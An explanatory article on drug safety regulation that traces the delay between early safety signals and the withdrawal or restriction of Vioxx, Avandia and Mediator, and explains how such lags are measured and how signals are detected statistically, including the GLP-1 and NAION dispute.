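# The lag between safety signals and the withdrawal of drugs such as Vioxx and Avandia

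## How drugs are approved, watched and removed

A regulator approves a medicine for general sale when it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular use. The trials behind that judgement cover a few hundred or a few thousand people. Once the drug is on the market, millions may take it, some of them for years, and harms can appear that the trials missed. The first hint is a safety signal, which is information that suggests the drug may cause a previously unknown harm, or more of a known harm than doctors had thought, and that needs checking. Some signals prove unfounded, but others are early evidence of a dangerous drug, and several such drugs stayed on sale for years afterwards. The lag is the time from a stated first signal to the drug's withdrawal or restriction.

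### The regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs through its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER). CDER's Office of New Drugs handles applications. A separate office, now called the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, monitors drugs after approval, largely through adverse event reports from patients, health professionals and manufacturers, as FDA's *CDER Conversation* describes.

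In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission then issues a legally binding decision based on it. National agencies work alongside the EMA and can act on drugs in their own countries. The French agency, then called Afssaps, was responsible for Mediator. The British agency is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). While Britain belonged to the EU, the MHRA argued its case through the EMA. In 2010, according to *BMJ Recommends Pulling Avandia*, it told the EMA that Avandia "no longer has a place on the UK market".

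The company that holds a drug's approval, called the sponsor, is responsible for running its trials. Regulators seldom run their own, so they often learn what a trial found from the party with the most money at stake.

### Why trials before approval miss harms

The FDA generally wants at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains. Sponsors size those trials to show that the drug works, which takes far fewer people than showing that it is safe. Berlin, Glasser and Ellenberg found that for most drugs, only about 500 to 3,000 people take part in studies before marketing, and for fairly short periods.

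If a drug causes liver failure in one user out of 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 participants is about 26%, even if all of them took the drug. The US National Academies pointed out in their review of drug safety that when an event is that rare, nobody can tell whether the drug caused a case or it would have happened anyway.

Trials before approval are also often short. Under ICH E1, an international guideline that the FDA publishes, 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to detect delayed harms of moderate frequency, and about 100 patients should have taken the drug for a full year. If a drug gave 3% of its users a heart attack every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of those 100 patients had one. Joseph Ross of Yale University and colleagues noted that most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients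 and follow them for six months or less (Medical Xpress, 2017).

Trials typically leave out older people, pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale. Many trials also measure a surrogate, a laboratory value that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood sugar is the surrogate for most diabetes drugs, and a trial that tracks it for six months may provide almost no evidence about the risk of heart attacks.

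Vioxx, a painkiller, shows several of these gaps. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in November 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it in the studies before approval, a large number by the standards above, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. But those trials lasted only three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004). In the placebo trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, the excess appeared only after eighteen months. Short follow-up is probably not the whole explanation, though. Karha and Topol also pointed out that in an earlier trial at a higher dose, the difference between Vioxx and its comparator began to appear within 30 days.

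Regulators could demand much larger and longer trials before approval, but patients would then wait longer for useful drugs. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Scientist that approving drugs on incomplete information "is not a flaw", though it guarantees that problems will emerge later. In the study by Ross and colleagues, nearly a third of the more than 200 drugs, which the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010, later had a safety event such as a new boxed warning or an official safety communication. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

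### Reading a trial result

Most of the disputes over these drugs depend on a few statistical terms, which can be explained with an invented trial. A company gives a new painkiller to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000, and follows everyone for a year. Fifteen people on the drug have a heart attack, compared with ten on placebo.

The rates are 1.5% and 1.0%. Dividing the first by the second gives a relative risk of 1.5, which a newspaper would report as a 50% increase. The absolute difference is half a percentage point, or five extra heart attacks for every thousand people who take the drug for a year. Published analyses often give an odds ratio instead (15/985 divided by 10/990, or 1.51), or a hazard ratio, which also accounts for when the events happen. For uncommon events, the relative risk, odds ratio and hazard ratio are usually close.

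With only 25 heart attacks in all, luck could easily have moved the result. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data. The standard calculation works on the logarithm of the relative risk, whose standard error here is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{15}-\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{10}-\tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.41$$

Dividing and multiplying 1.5 by $e^{1.96\times 0.41}$, about 2.2, gives an interval from 0.68 to 3.32. So the trial is equally compatible with the drug preventing a third of heart attacks and with it more than tripling them.

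The p-value is another way to describe this uncertainty. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and here it is about 0.32. A result that is not significant does not show that a drug has no effect, though people often read it that way, so the invented trial gives no grounds for calling the painkiller safe.

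If the trial were ten times larger and the rates stayed the same, 150 of 10,000 people on the drug and 100 of 10,000 on placebo would have a heart attack. The relative risk would still be 1.5, but the confidence interval would shrink to 1.17 to 1.93 and the p-value would drop to about 0.002. With 20,000 people in the trial, the evidence against the drug would be strong, even though the drug would be no more dangerous than before.

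Regulators sometimes act on evidence that is not statistically significant. In April 2006 the FDA added a warning about heart attacks to the label of Avandia, a diabetes drug, because it considered a trial's finding clinically important even though the result was not statistically significant. Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA commissioner, described that decision to a House committee in June 2007 and warned against confusing relative with absolute risk. He explained that if Avandia raised the risk of a heart attack by 30%, a patient's yearly risk of 2% would rise to 2.6%, not to 30%.

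### What a regulator can do after approval

The mildest formal step is to change the label, which is the official prescribing information. In the United States, the label's most prominent caution is the boxed warning, which the FDA (2007) calls its "strongest form of warning". Doctors can still prescribe the drug after a warning is added. The regulator can also ask for more evidence while the drug stays on sale, as the FDA did in 2007 when it had Avandia's maker agree to a new long-term trial.

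A restriction limits who may get a drug. In the United States, the FDA can impose one through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The Hospitalist reported that when the FDA put Avandia under a REMS in September 2010, new patients could get it only if pioglitazone, the closest alternative, had failed to control their blood sugar or if they could not take pioglitazone. Existing patients could stay on Avandia if they acknowledged that they understood its risks to the heart.

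Suspension halts a drug's authorisation but allows it to be restored later. When the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending Avandia, it said the drug could return only if convincing data identified a group of patients in whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Withdrawal, by either the company or the regulator, ends a drug's sale in a country.

Warnings are far more common than removals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on less evidence than usual, between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-three later received new warnings or precautions, six received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first safety action of any kind was 2.2 years. Cancer patients and their doctors accept risks that would be unacceptable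 in an arthritis drug, so these proportions may not apply to other medicines.

### Vioxx, Avandia and Mediator

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller from the American company Merck. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain, after studies suggested that it caused fewer stomach ulcers than ibuprofen. A trial published in 2000 raised concern that it might cause heart attacks and strokes, and in April 2002 the FDA approved a label that described the finding. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) stresses that Merck made the decision independently of the agency. By the time of the withdrawal, more than 84 million people had taken Vioxx and two million were still taking it, according to Merck figures reported by Connecticut Public (2004).

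Avandia (rosiglitazone), from the British company GlaxoSmithKline, lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. It was approved in the United States in May 1999 and in the European Union in July 2000, and millions of patients took it over the following decade (Associated Press, 2010). Doctors knew early on that it could cause fluid retention and worsen heart failure, but the dispute was over heart attacks. John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, suggested at scientific meetings in 1999 that the drug might carry cardiovascular risks, according to a Senate Finance Committee staff report. The question reached the general public only on 21 May 2007, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen published an analysis of 42 trials. On 23 September 2010 the FDA restricted the drug and the EMA recommended its suspension. The FDA removed its limits on prescribing and dispensing in 2013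 and later ended the rest of the restriction programme (FDA, 2015).

The French company Servier began selling Mediator (benfluorex) in France in 1976. Its official uses were diabetes and high blood fats, but doctors also prescribed it widely as an appetite suppressant, and about five million people took it (Lloyd Parry, 2010, *Diabetes drug may have killed 500 in France*). It damaged heart valves and caused pulmonary arterial hypertension, a dangerous rise of pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, had criticised the medicine since 1986. Its *The Mediator° disaster, in brief* dates the first French report of valve disease to 1999, in Marseille, and says that the agency buried and then forgot the case. Prescrire wrote about a Spanish case in 2003. France suspended the drug in November 2009, and the European Commission barred it from the rest of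 the EU market in June 2010.

| Drug | Approval or first sale | First public signal | First label warning of the disputed harm | Withdrawal or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | May 1999 (US) | 2000: trial against another painkiller | April 2002 (US) | 30 September 2004: Merck withdraws it worldwide |
| Avandia | May 1999 (US); July 2000 (EU) | 1999: talks at scientific meetings; or May 2007: analysis of 42 trials | April 2006 (US) | 23 September 2010: restriction in the US, recommended suspension in the EU |
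| Mediator | 1976 (France) | 2003: Spanish valve case in print (a French case had reached the agency in 1999) | None in the French label by 2009 | November 2009: suspension in France |

The dates in the signal column are the least certain part of the table. Avandia's lag to September 2010 is about eleven years if counted from Buse's talks in 1999, but three years and four months if counted from Nissen's analysis. The American label already carried a warning before that analysis.

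### Acting late and acting early

When a signal appears, the regulator does not know whether it is real. If a million people take the invented painkiller and its relative risk really is 1.5, each year of waiting leads to 5,000 extra heart attacks. If the small trial's result was a fluke, removing the drug prevents none, and a million people lose a painkiller that worked for them. Some will switch to a drug that suits them less well or has dangers of its own. The 20,000-person trial would largely settle the question, but it takes time to run, and people will keep taking the drug until it finishes unless the regulator acts first.

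In 2007, von Eschenbach argued for patience over Avandia, saying that patients frightened by an early warning might stop treatment on their own and lose control of their blood sugar to avoid a heart risk that was small and perhaps not real. Karha and Topol argued that waiting for more data on Vioxx had very likely contributed to tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes. Neither side was neutral. Von Eschenbach, as commissioner, was defending his agency's conduct, while Karha and Topol, both cardiologists, wrote after the placebo trial had confirmed a danger that their own group had pointed to in 2001.

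Whether to withdraw a drug depends a good deal on what patients would lose if the alarm were false. People with arthritis had other painkillers, which Merck gave as one of its reasons for withdrawing Vioxx, although it believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label (PBS, 2004). Mediator's patients had even less to lose, if Prescrire was right that nobody had shown convincingly that the drug helped in diabetes. Avandia is a harder case because it did lower blood sugar, and the FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013 because the data had not demonstrated a higher risk of heart attack than with the standard diabetes drugs metformin and sulfonylurea. On that reading, the 2010 restriction kept patients off a working treatment because of a risk that the evidence never established.

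## How long withdrawals take and how the delay is measured

As the Avandia dates show, the length of a lag depends on which event counts as the first signal. It also depends on which end date is chosen. The broadest averages come from three systematic reviews by one group at the University of Oxford. The typical lag varies from one to six years across the reviews, mostly because they cover different drugs.

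### Choosing the start and the end

The earliest starting point for measuring the delay is usually the first case report, in which a doctor describes a patient who fell ill after taking the drug. Researchers can find its date in a journal database, but a single illness may be a coincidence. Counting from the first reported death limits the measure to the gravest harm, and a single death may also be a coincidence. A third option is the date when the drug's trials, taken together, first showed a statistically significant excess of harm. This is much stronger evidence, but often nobody combines the trials until years later, so the harm may have been detectable long before anyone knew of it. The first worrying analysis inside the company is the fairest starting point for judging the company's conduct, but outsiders seldom learn of it unless a lawsuit or an official inquiry brings out the documents.

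A case may also be published long after the authorities or the company first heard of it. France suspended Mediator about ten years after the Marseille case, but only about six years after the published Spanish one. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) gives another example, dithiazanine iodide, a treatment for worms. Only two of eight deaths from the drug were reported in journals, and the other six were in a company brochure.

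The end date of the lag can be the first withdrawal in any country, the withdrawal in one particular country, or the withdrawal everywhere. For metamizole, a painkiller, the choice makes a difference of decades. Onakpoya and colleagues date the first reported death to 1952 and the first withdrawals, in Norway and Sweden, to 1974, a lag of 22 years. Sweden allowed the drug back on the market in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and India acted later. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) reports that metamizole is banned in the United States but still available in other markets. If the end date is worldwide withdrawal, the lag is already more than 70 years and has not ended.

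Official lists can be slow to reflect a withdrawal. Thioridazine left the market worldwide in 2005, yet *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* counts it on 39 national lists of priority medicines, and Avandia on 18. A listing doesn't prove that pharmacies still stock the drug, but it makes the date of a worldwide withdrawal hard to verify.

### The three Oxford reviews

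The largest review, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), drew on World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and reference books. It excluded herbal and non-prescription products and anything withdrawn for purely commercial reasons. For each remaining drug, it measured the lag from the first published report of the reaction that led to withdrawal to the first withdrawal in any country. The search for first reports included following references back to find earlier ones. Using the earliest report found makes the lag as long as the literature allows, though counting only to the first withdrawal keeps it as short as possible from that starting point.

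The 2015 review covers only drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. The third review, *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covers drugs that a manufacturer or regulator explicitly said it was withdrawing everywhere.

| Sample | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 products withdrawn 1953–2013 | First published report of the reaction | First withdrawal in any country | Median 6 years; middle half of the drugs, 1 to 15 years |
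| 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths (lags for the 81 launched after 1950) | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | 38% within 1 year, 15% in the second year, 47% after more than 2 years |
| 40 drugs withdrawn worldwide | First published report of the reaction | Worldwide withdrawal | Median 1 year; middle half of the drugs, 0 to 5.8 years |

The worldwide lag is shorter, at one year, because the 40 drugs behind that figure all came on sale in 1950 or later, and nearly all were withdrawn after 1980. For any single drug, the worldwide lag can't be the shorter one, since worldwide withdrawal can't come before withdrawal in the first country. Before 1980, only one of the 71 drugs withdrawn anywhere was withdrawn worldwide, while from 1980 on the share was about 14%. The larger review also includes much older drugs, whose dangers appeared in print long before modern drug regulation.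 For example, the first reported death from phenobarbital, a sedative, was in 1929, and Sweden withdrew it in 1985. When Onakpoya and colleagues restricted the 462 products to those launched after 1960, the median lag fell from six years to three.

The 40 drugs were also more obviously dangerous. Of the worldwide withdrawals, 68% involved deaths, compared with 25% of the 462. In 27 of the 40 cases, the manufacturer acted first. A company can stop selling a drug everywhere at once, whereas a regulator can act only in its own territory. All but one of the 40 drugs were withdrawn worldwide within a year of their first national withdrawal.

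So both medians can be right. For a drug launched in recent decades, three years is probably a better guide than six, and the one-year figure describes the cases in which a company or regulator acted decisively. None of these figures is very precise, because the reviewers recorded only calendar years, so a lag of "one year" could be anything from a few days, if it spanned New Year, to almost two years.

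### Whether lags have shortened

Drugs now leave the market sooner after launch than they used to, but Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this mainly to earlier reports of harm. The time from the first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently for drugs launched after 1960. The review of drugs withdrawn after deaths gave the same result. In the larger review, however, over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample.

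Lags plotted against launch year will appear to shrink even if regulators have become no faster, because newer drugs have had less time to be withdrawn. A review that ended in 2014 could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was reported as harmful and withdrawn within nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1965 had almost fifty years. Since this effect should have produced an apparent improvement, the lack of a consistent one after 1960 is probably real.

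The age of the data is a fair objection to the headline median. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, argued that medicines launched before the reforms that followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, have little relevance to drug safety today. He also wanted researchers to compare withdrawals with approvals and safety warnings from the same period. The post-1960 figures partly address his first point but not his second.

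Newer datasets do not settle how long withdrawals usually take. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) covers 15 drugs and one medical device with very serious reactions that doctors had reported between 1997 and 2019. Six of the drugs and the device left the American market, a median of five years after a doctor's first report. The median time to a warning, usually a boxed one, was 7.5 years. But the researchers found their cases through a network of colleagues, and they looked for products with more than $1 billion in sales and either enormous legal settlements or at least 1,000 injured people. A long delay with a best-selling drug contributes to high injury counts, so the sample probably overrepresents slow cases.

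The most recent catalogue, by Bindel and Seifert, lists 166 drugs removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026. It gives the year and reason for most removals but not the date of the first signal, so calculating the lag requires further research. It also misclassifies at least one removal, describing Vioxx as banned by the FDA although Merck withdrew it.

### Vioxx counted from different dates

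Vioxx has an unusually firm end date, 30 September 2004, so it shows clearly how much the measured delay depends on the start date. After the withdrawal, researchers pooled all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of the drug and calculated what the combined data would have shown at successive dates. The table gives the delay from the end of each month.

| Start | What had happened | Lag to 30 September 2004 |
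|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Merck had given the FDA its trial against naproxen | 4 years 3 months |
| December 2000 | Pooled trials showed an excess of harm, p = 0.07 | 3 years 9 months |
| June 2001 | Pooled p-value reached 0.05 | 3 years 3 months |
| April 2002 | Pooled p-value was 0.02, and the FDA had approved a label describing the heart risk | 2 years 5 months |

The June 2000 date comes from *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Even without that date, the pooled analysis gives lags from 29 to 45 months for the same drug, trials and withdrawal.

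The p-value reached 0.05 in June 2001, but this alone does not make that month the correct start, because repeatedly testing accumulating data raises the odds of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests of a harmless drug, the chance that at least one reaches significance is about 14%, not 5%. December 2000 is a reasonable start for judging Merck, which held the trial data, but less so for judging doctors, who could not have done the calculation. A lag counted from April 2002, the month of the new label, measures how long the drug stayed on the market with a warning instead of being withdrawn.

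The researchers who chose these dates had a conflict of interest. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, some of whom worked on the pooled analysis, wrote that they had taken part in the Vioxx litigation at the request of plaintiffs. An early start date helps a plaintiff's case, though the conflict doesn't make the calculation wrong.

British patient records give two more possible dates for the first detectable signal about Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure to test how soon after the UK launch on 20 May 1999 the danger could have been detected. When these patients were compared with similar Vioxx users, the association between the drug and these events became significant three years after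 launch, two years and four months before the withdrawal. When each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event was compared with the same patient's earlier use, the association became significant after two years, which lengthens the lag to three years and four months.

The first comparison estimated a relative risk of 1.48 after two years and 1.46 after three, with a narrower confidence interval in the third year. The second estimated 3.94 after two years, which is probably too high. Prescribing of a new drug grows quickly from zero, so patients are more likely to be taking it at any given time than a few months earlier, whether or not it harms them.

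### The drugs missing from the figures

The Oxford reviews include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn in at least one country. They omit dangerous drugs that no country has yet withdrawn, which makes the average lag look too short. They also omit drugs that attracted an alarming report but turned out to be safe enough to keep, which makes the drawbacks of early withdrawal look smaller than they would be.

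To illustrate the second problem, suppose 100 drugs each attract a first report of serious harm. Five are dangerous and leave the market six years later, and the other 95 are safe enough to stay. A review of withdrawn drugs would include only the five and find a median lag of six years. A reader might conclude that regulators should act on first reports, which would prevent six years of harm from the five drugs but also take 95 useful ones away from patients.

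Few drugs that receive an official safety alert are withdrawn, though the exact proportion is uncertain. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* puts it at about 5% to 7%. Most of the other alerts were not false alarms, since many led to a new warning or a limit on use. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by starting from every drug approved in a given period. *How safe are new drugs?* did this for Canada and found that 4.2% of the drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 were later withdrawn, with no difference between the four five-year periods. This figure does not measure how long the withdrawals took.

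In a table of lags, the quick removal of a drug over a false alarm would look like a success. Doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, left the US market in 1983 after lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Later research disproved the link, and the drug returned in 2013, according to Bindel and Seifert.

Hindsight also complicates measuring the delay, because once a drug has been withdrawn, its first case report looks like an ignored warning, though at the time it was one of many. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a study of 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals described in 1997. Researchers had never examined 52 of them further, and controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three. The other 60 were not all false, but a regulator reading the reports in 1997 would have had little way to pick out the three.

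The British study of Vioxx has the same advantage over a regulator in 2001, because its researchers already knew which drug to examine and which illnesses to count. Opinion at the time of the withdrawal was also less settled than the pooled analysis suggests. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, in the Medical Journal of Australia, held that there had been no conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials until the placebo-controlled trial that led to the drug's withdrawal.

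In their 2015 review, Onakpoya and colleagues concluded that some deaths could have been avoided, and they suggested that regulators could temporarily suspend a drug after a reported death while gathering more information. They cited natalizumab, which was withdrawn after deaths and later returned with safeguards. But few case reports are ever confirmed, so suspending drugs on that basis would interrupt many treatments unnecessarily.

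They also suggested, more defensibly, that when trials record deaths, a regulator could use a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95% to decide whether a signal deserves investigation. The pooled Vioxx result of December 2000, which combined deaths with heart attacks, strokes and similar events, would have met that standard, since its p-value was below 0.10. The looser standard would put about twice as many harmless drugs under investigation, but they could stay on sale in the meantime.

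## Telling a signal from background illness

Most illnesses that a drug can cause also occur without it, and the more common an illness already is, the harder it is to notice the extra cases the drug causes. Suppose a doctor has 200 patients on a new drug for a year. If one of them dies of liver failure, the doctor will look for a cause and readily suspect the drug. If the drug instead raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.5%, the doctor can expect three heart attacks rather than two, and has no reason to blame the drug for any of them.

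A handful of cases can be enough to implicate a drug when the injury is rare and distinctive, but not when it is as common as a heart attack, the harm linked to Vioxx. Sitaxentan, a treatment for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, left the European market in 2010 after two cases of fatal liver injury (McNaughton, Huet and Shakir, 2014, *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*). Regulators had known since approval that it could harm the liver, which made the two cases more persuasive.

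Doctors are less likely to report an illness they were expecting. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* estimates that only about 5% to 10% of serious events are reported, and that the share is probably lower for tumour growth in cancer patients, which looks like the normal course of the disease. A heart attack in a 70-year-old with diabetes is just as easy to attribute to age and diabetes instead of the drug.

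### Comparing reports

Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects in large databases, such as the main American one, long called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). These databases cover people who fell ill but not people who took the drug safely, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a drug's users fall ill. Analysts instead check whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others. For example, they might compare liver failure's share of the reports about a painkiller with its share of the reports about all other drugs.

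| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 499,000 | 500,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}=\frac{20/1{,}000}{1{,}000/500{,}000}=10$$

Liver failure makes up ten times as large a share of the painkiller's reports as of the rest, which would justify an investigation. The MHRA uses this ratio, while the Dutch reporting centre uses the reporting odds ratio, (a/b)/(c/d), according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. Here the odds ratio is 10.2.

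Suppose a million people take the painkiller and it raises their yearly heart attacks from 10,000 to 15,000. If doctors report one heart attack in a thousand, 15 of the painkiller's 1,000 reports will concern heart attacks. If heart attacks also make up 1.5% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even though the painkiller causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

The ratio can also change without any change in the drug's danger. If news coverage prompts doctors to send in 500 reports of stomach bleeding from the painkiller, the ratio for liver failure drops from 10 to 6.7. If coverage of liver failure instead prompts 20 more reports of it, the ratio nearly doubles. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes this effect of publicity, and also says that reports tend to surge just after a drug's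 launch and then decline.

A current dispute over GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Ozempic and Wegovy (both semaglutide), shows how large these distortions can be. The suspected harm is non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which poor blood flow to the optic nerve causes sudden, painless and often permanent loss of vision in one eye. *GLP-1 Drugs Ozempic, Wegovy Linked to Rare Blinding Condition* reports that neuro-ophthalmologist Joseph Rizzo and his colleagues began studying the possible link after three patients, all taking semaglutide, were diagnosed with NAION in a single week.

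By the end of 2024, FAERS held 96 reports of NAION with GLP-1 drugs, 83 of them for semaglutide. *Disproportionality analysis on semaglutide and nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy* (2025) calculated a reporting odds ratio of 17.57 for semaglutide, with a confidence interval from 13.93 to 21.90. But 53 of the 96 reports arrived in the last three months of 2024, after Rizzo's paper came out. The narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for any extra reports the paper may have prompted. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025), which drew on several large studies of patients, put the relative risk at about two.

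National counts vary just as much. The Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* lists 28 Danish reports with semaglutide by 31 May 2025. The MHRA's *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)* lists three in Britain by 1 August 2025, although Britain has more than ten times Denmark's population. Roughly 10.2 million packs were dispensed in five years, or about 780,000 years of treatment if a pack lasts four weeks. At the MHRA's figure of one extra case per 10,000 patients a year, that would mean nearly 80 extra cases.

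Reporting ratios have some value as a guide to risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 drug reactions in which higher reporting ratios went with higher relative risks in studies of patients. However, the researchers chose reactions already established well enough for European regulators to act on, so the comparison left out false alarms.

### How many patients a trial needs

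A randomised trial can record every heart attack among its participants, whether or not a doctor suspects the drug, and chance decides who gets the drug. The difficulty is size. Statisticians start from the share of patients they expect to have the event without the drug, $p_1$, and the share they want to be able to detect with it, $p_2$. They also choose the trial's power, which is the probability of a significant result if the increase is real. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of patients in each arm is about

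$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

If 1% of patients have a heart attack without the drug, a trial needs about 2,300 patients per arm to detect a doubling of that rate. It needs about 10,200 per arm to detect a 43% rise, the increase that Nissen's 2007 analysis reported for Avandia. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting the smaller increase takes more than four times as many.

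| Patients per arm | Power to detect a doubling | Power to detect a 43% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,500 | 62% | 19% |
| 2,300 | 80% | 26% |
| 10,200 | over 99% | 80% |

If a drug raises heart attacks by 43% and its sponsor runs five trials with 500 patients per arm, there is about a 62% chance that none of them gives a significant result. The sponsor could then truthfully announce that no trial had found a significant increase. Short trials make the increase even harder to detect. If the 1% background rate is yearly, a six-month trial needs about 20,500 patients per arm to detect the 43% rise. Pooling small trials recovers some of the lost statistical power but creates other problems, as the dispute over Avandia showed.

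Even a very large pool of trials can contain too few cases of a very rare illness to show whether a drug raises the risk. NDTV Profit's *Ozempic, Wegovy, Mounjaro Face New FDA Warning* reports that the FDA combined 126 trials of GLP-1 drugs with 134,253 patients and found 15 probable cases of NAION, ten on the drugs and five on placebo. The rates were 6.4 and 3.8 cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). The ratio is 1.7, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 4.9. A single trial with 80% power to detect that difference would need to follow about 1.2 million people in each arm for a year.

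### Cohort studies and Sentinel

A cohort study compares people who take a drug in ordinary practice with people who do not. Insurers and hospitals already hold the records, so researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of patients without recruiting anyone. Unlike a database of adverse-event reports, these records include users who stayed well. The FDA has access to such data through its Sentinel System, mainly insurance claims, some linked to medical records.

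The weakness of cohort studies is confounding, which occurs when the people who take a drug already differ from the others in ways that affect their risk. Suppose that an eye disease affects 60 in 100,000 people with severe diabetes each year, and 20 in 100,000 with mild diabetes. A new drug has no effect on the eyes, but doctors prefer it for severe cases, so three quarters of its users have severe diabetes, compared with a quarter of the patients on older drugs. The disease will affect 50 in 100,000 users of the new drug each year and 30 in 100,000 patients on older drugs, so the new drug will appear to raise the risk by two thirds.

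Early studies of NAION disagreed partly for this kind of reason. Patorno, Desai and colleagues (2025) reviewed them in *Risk of Non-arteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy (NAION) Following GLP-1 Receptor Agonist* before starting a Sentinel study. Rizzo's group, at a single specialist centre, had found 4.3 times the risk with semaglutide in patients with diabetes and 7.6 times in patients with overweight or obesity. Two Scandinavian studies also found an increase, but one had no comparison group on another drug and the other did not adjust for body weight or blood sugar. Two studies of an American network of health records found no increase. The background rate was also uncertain. American estimates ranged from 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 people over 50 each year, with 82 per 100,000 among those over 67.

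Patorno and colleagues therefore planned to compare people starting a GLP-1 drug with people starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes drug that doctors give to similar patients. They left out people treated only for obesity, who had no comparable alternative drug. They also planned to check the diagnosis codes in insurance claims against medical records, since nobody knew how often a code for NAION was right.

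The results depended on the comparison drug. Mint's *FDA flags potential vision loss risk linked to GLP-1 drugs* gives rates of 30 to 32 cases per 100,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs, 31 on SGLT2 inhibitors and 26 on DPP-4 inhibitors, a third class of diabetes drug. Only the difference from DPP-4 inhibitors was statistically significant. GLP-1 drugs may slightly raise the risk, or patients on DPP-4 inhibitors may have had a lower risk to begin with. The similar rate on SGLT2 inhibitors is reassuring but not conclusive. Patorno and colleagues had warned in advance that such a result could not entirely rule out a higher risk than with neither drug.

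Adjusting for differences between patients can increase an estimated effect. In a study of 102,361 US veterans that Consultant360 summarised, semaglutide users had 1.84 times the hazard of NAION of people on SGLT2 inhibitors. When the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable, the figure rose to 2.33. But researchers can adjust only for what the records contain. epocrates reported on two further cohort studies from July 2026, and the American team behind one cautioned that its "observed differences may reflect residual confounding".

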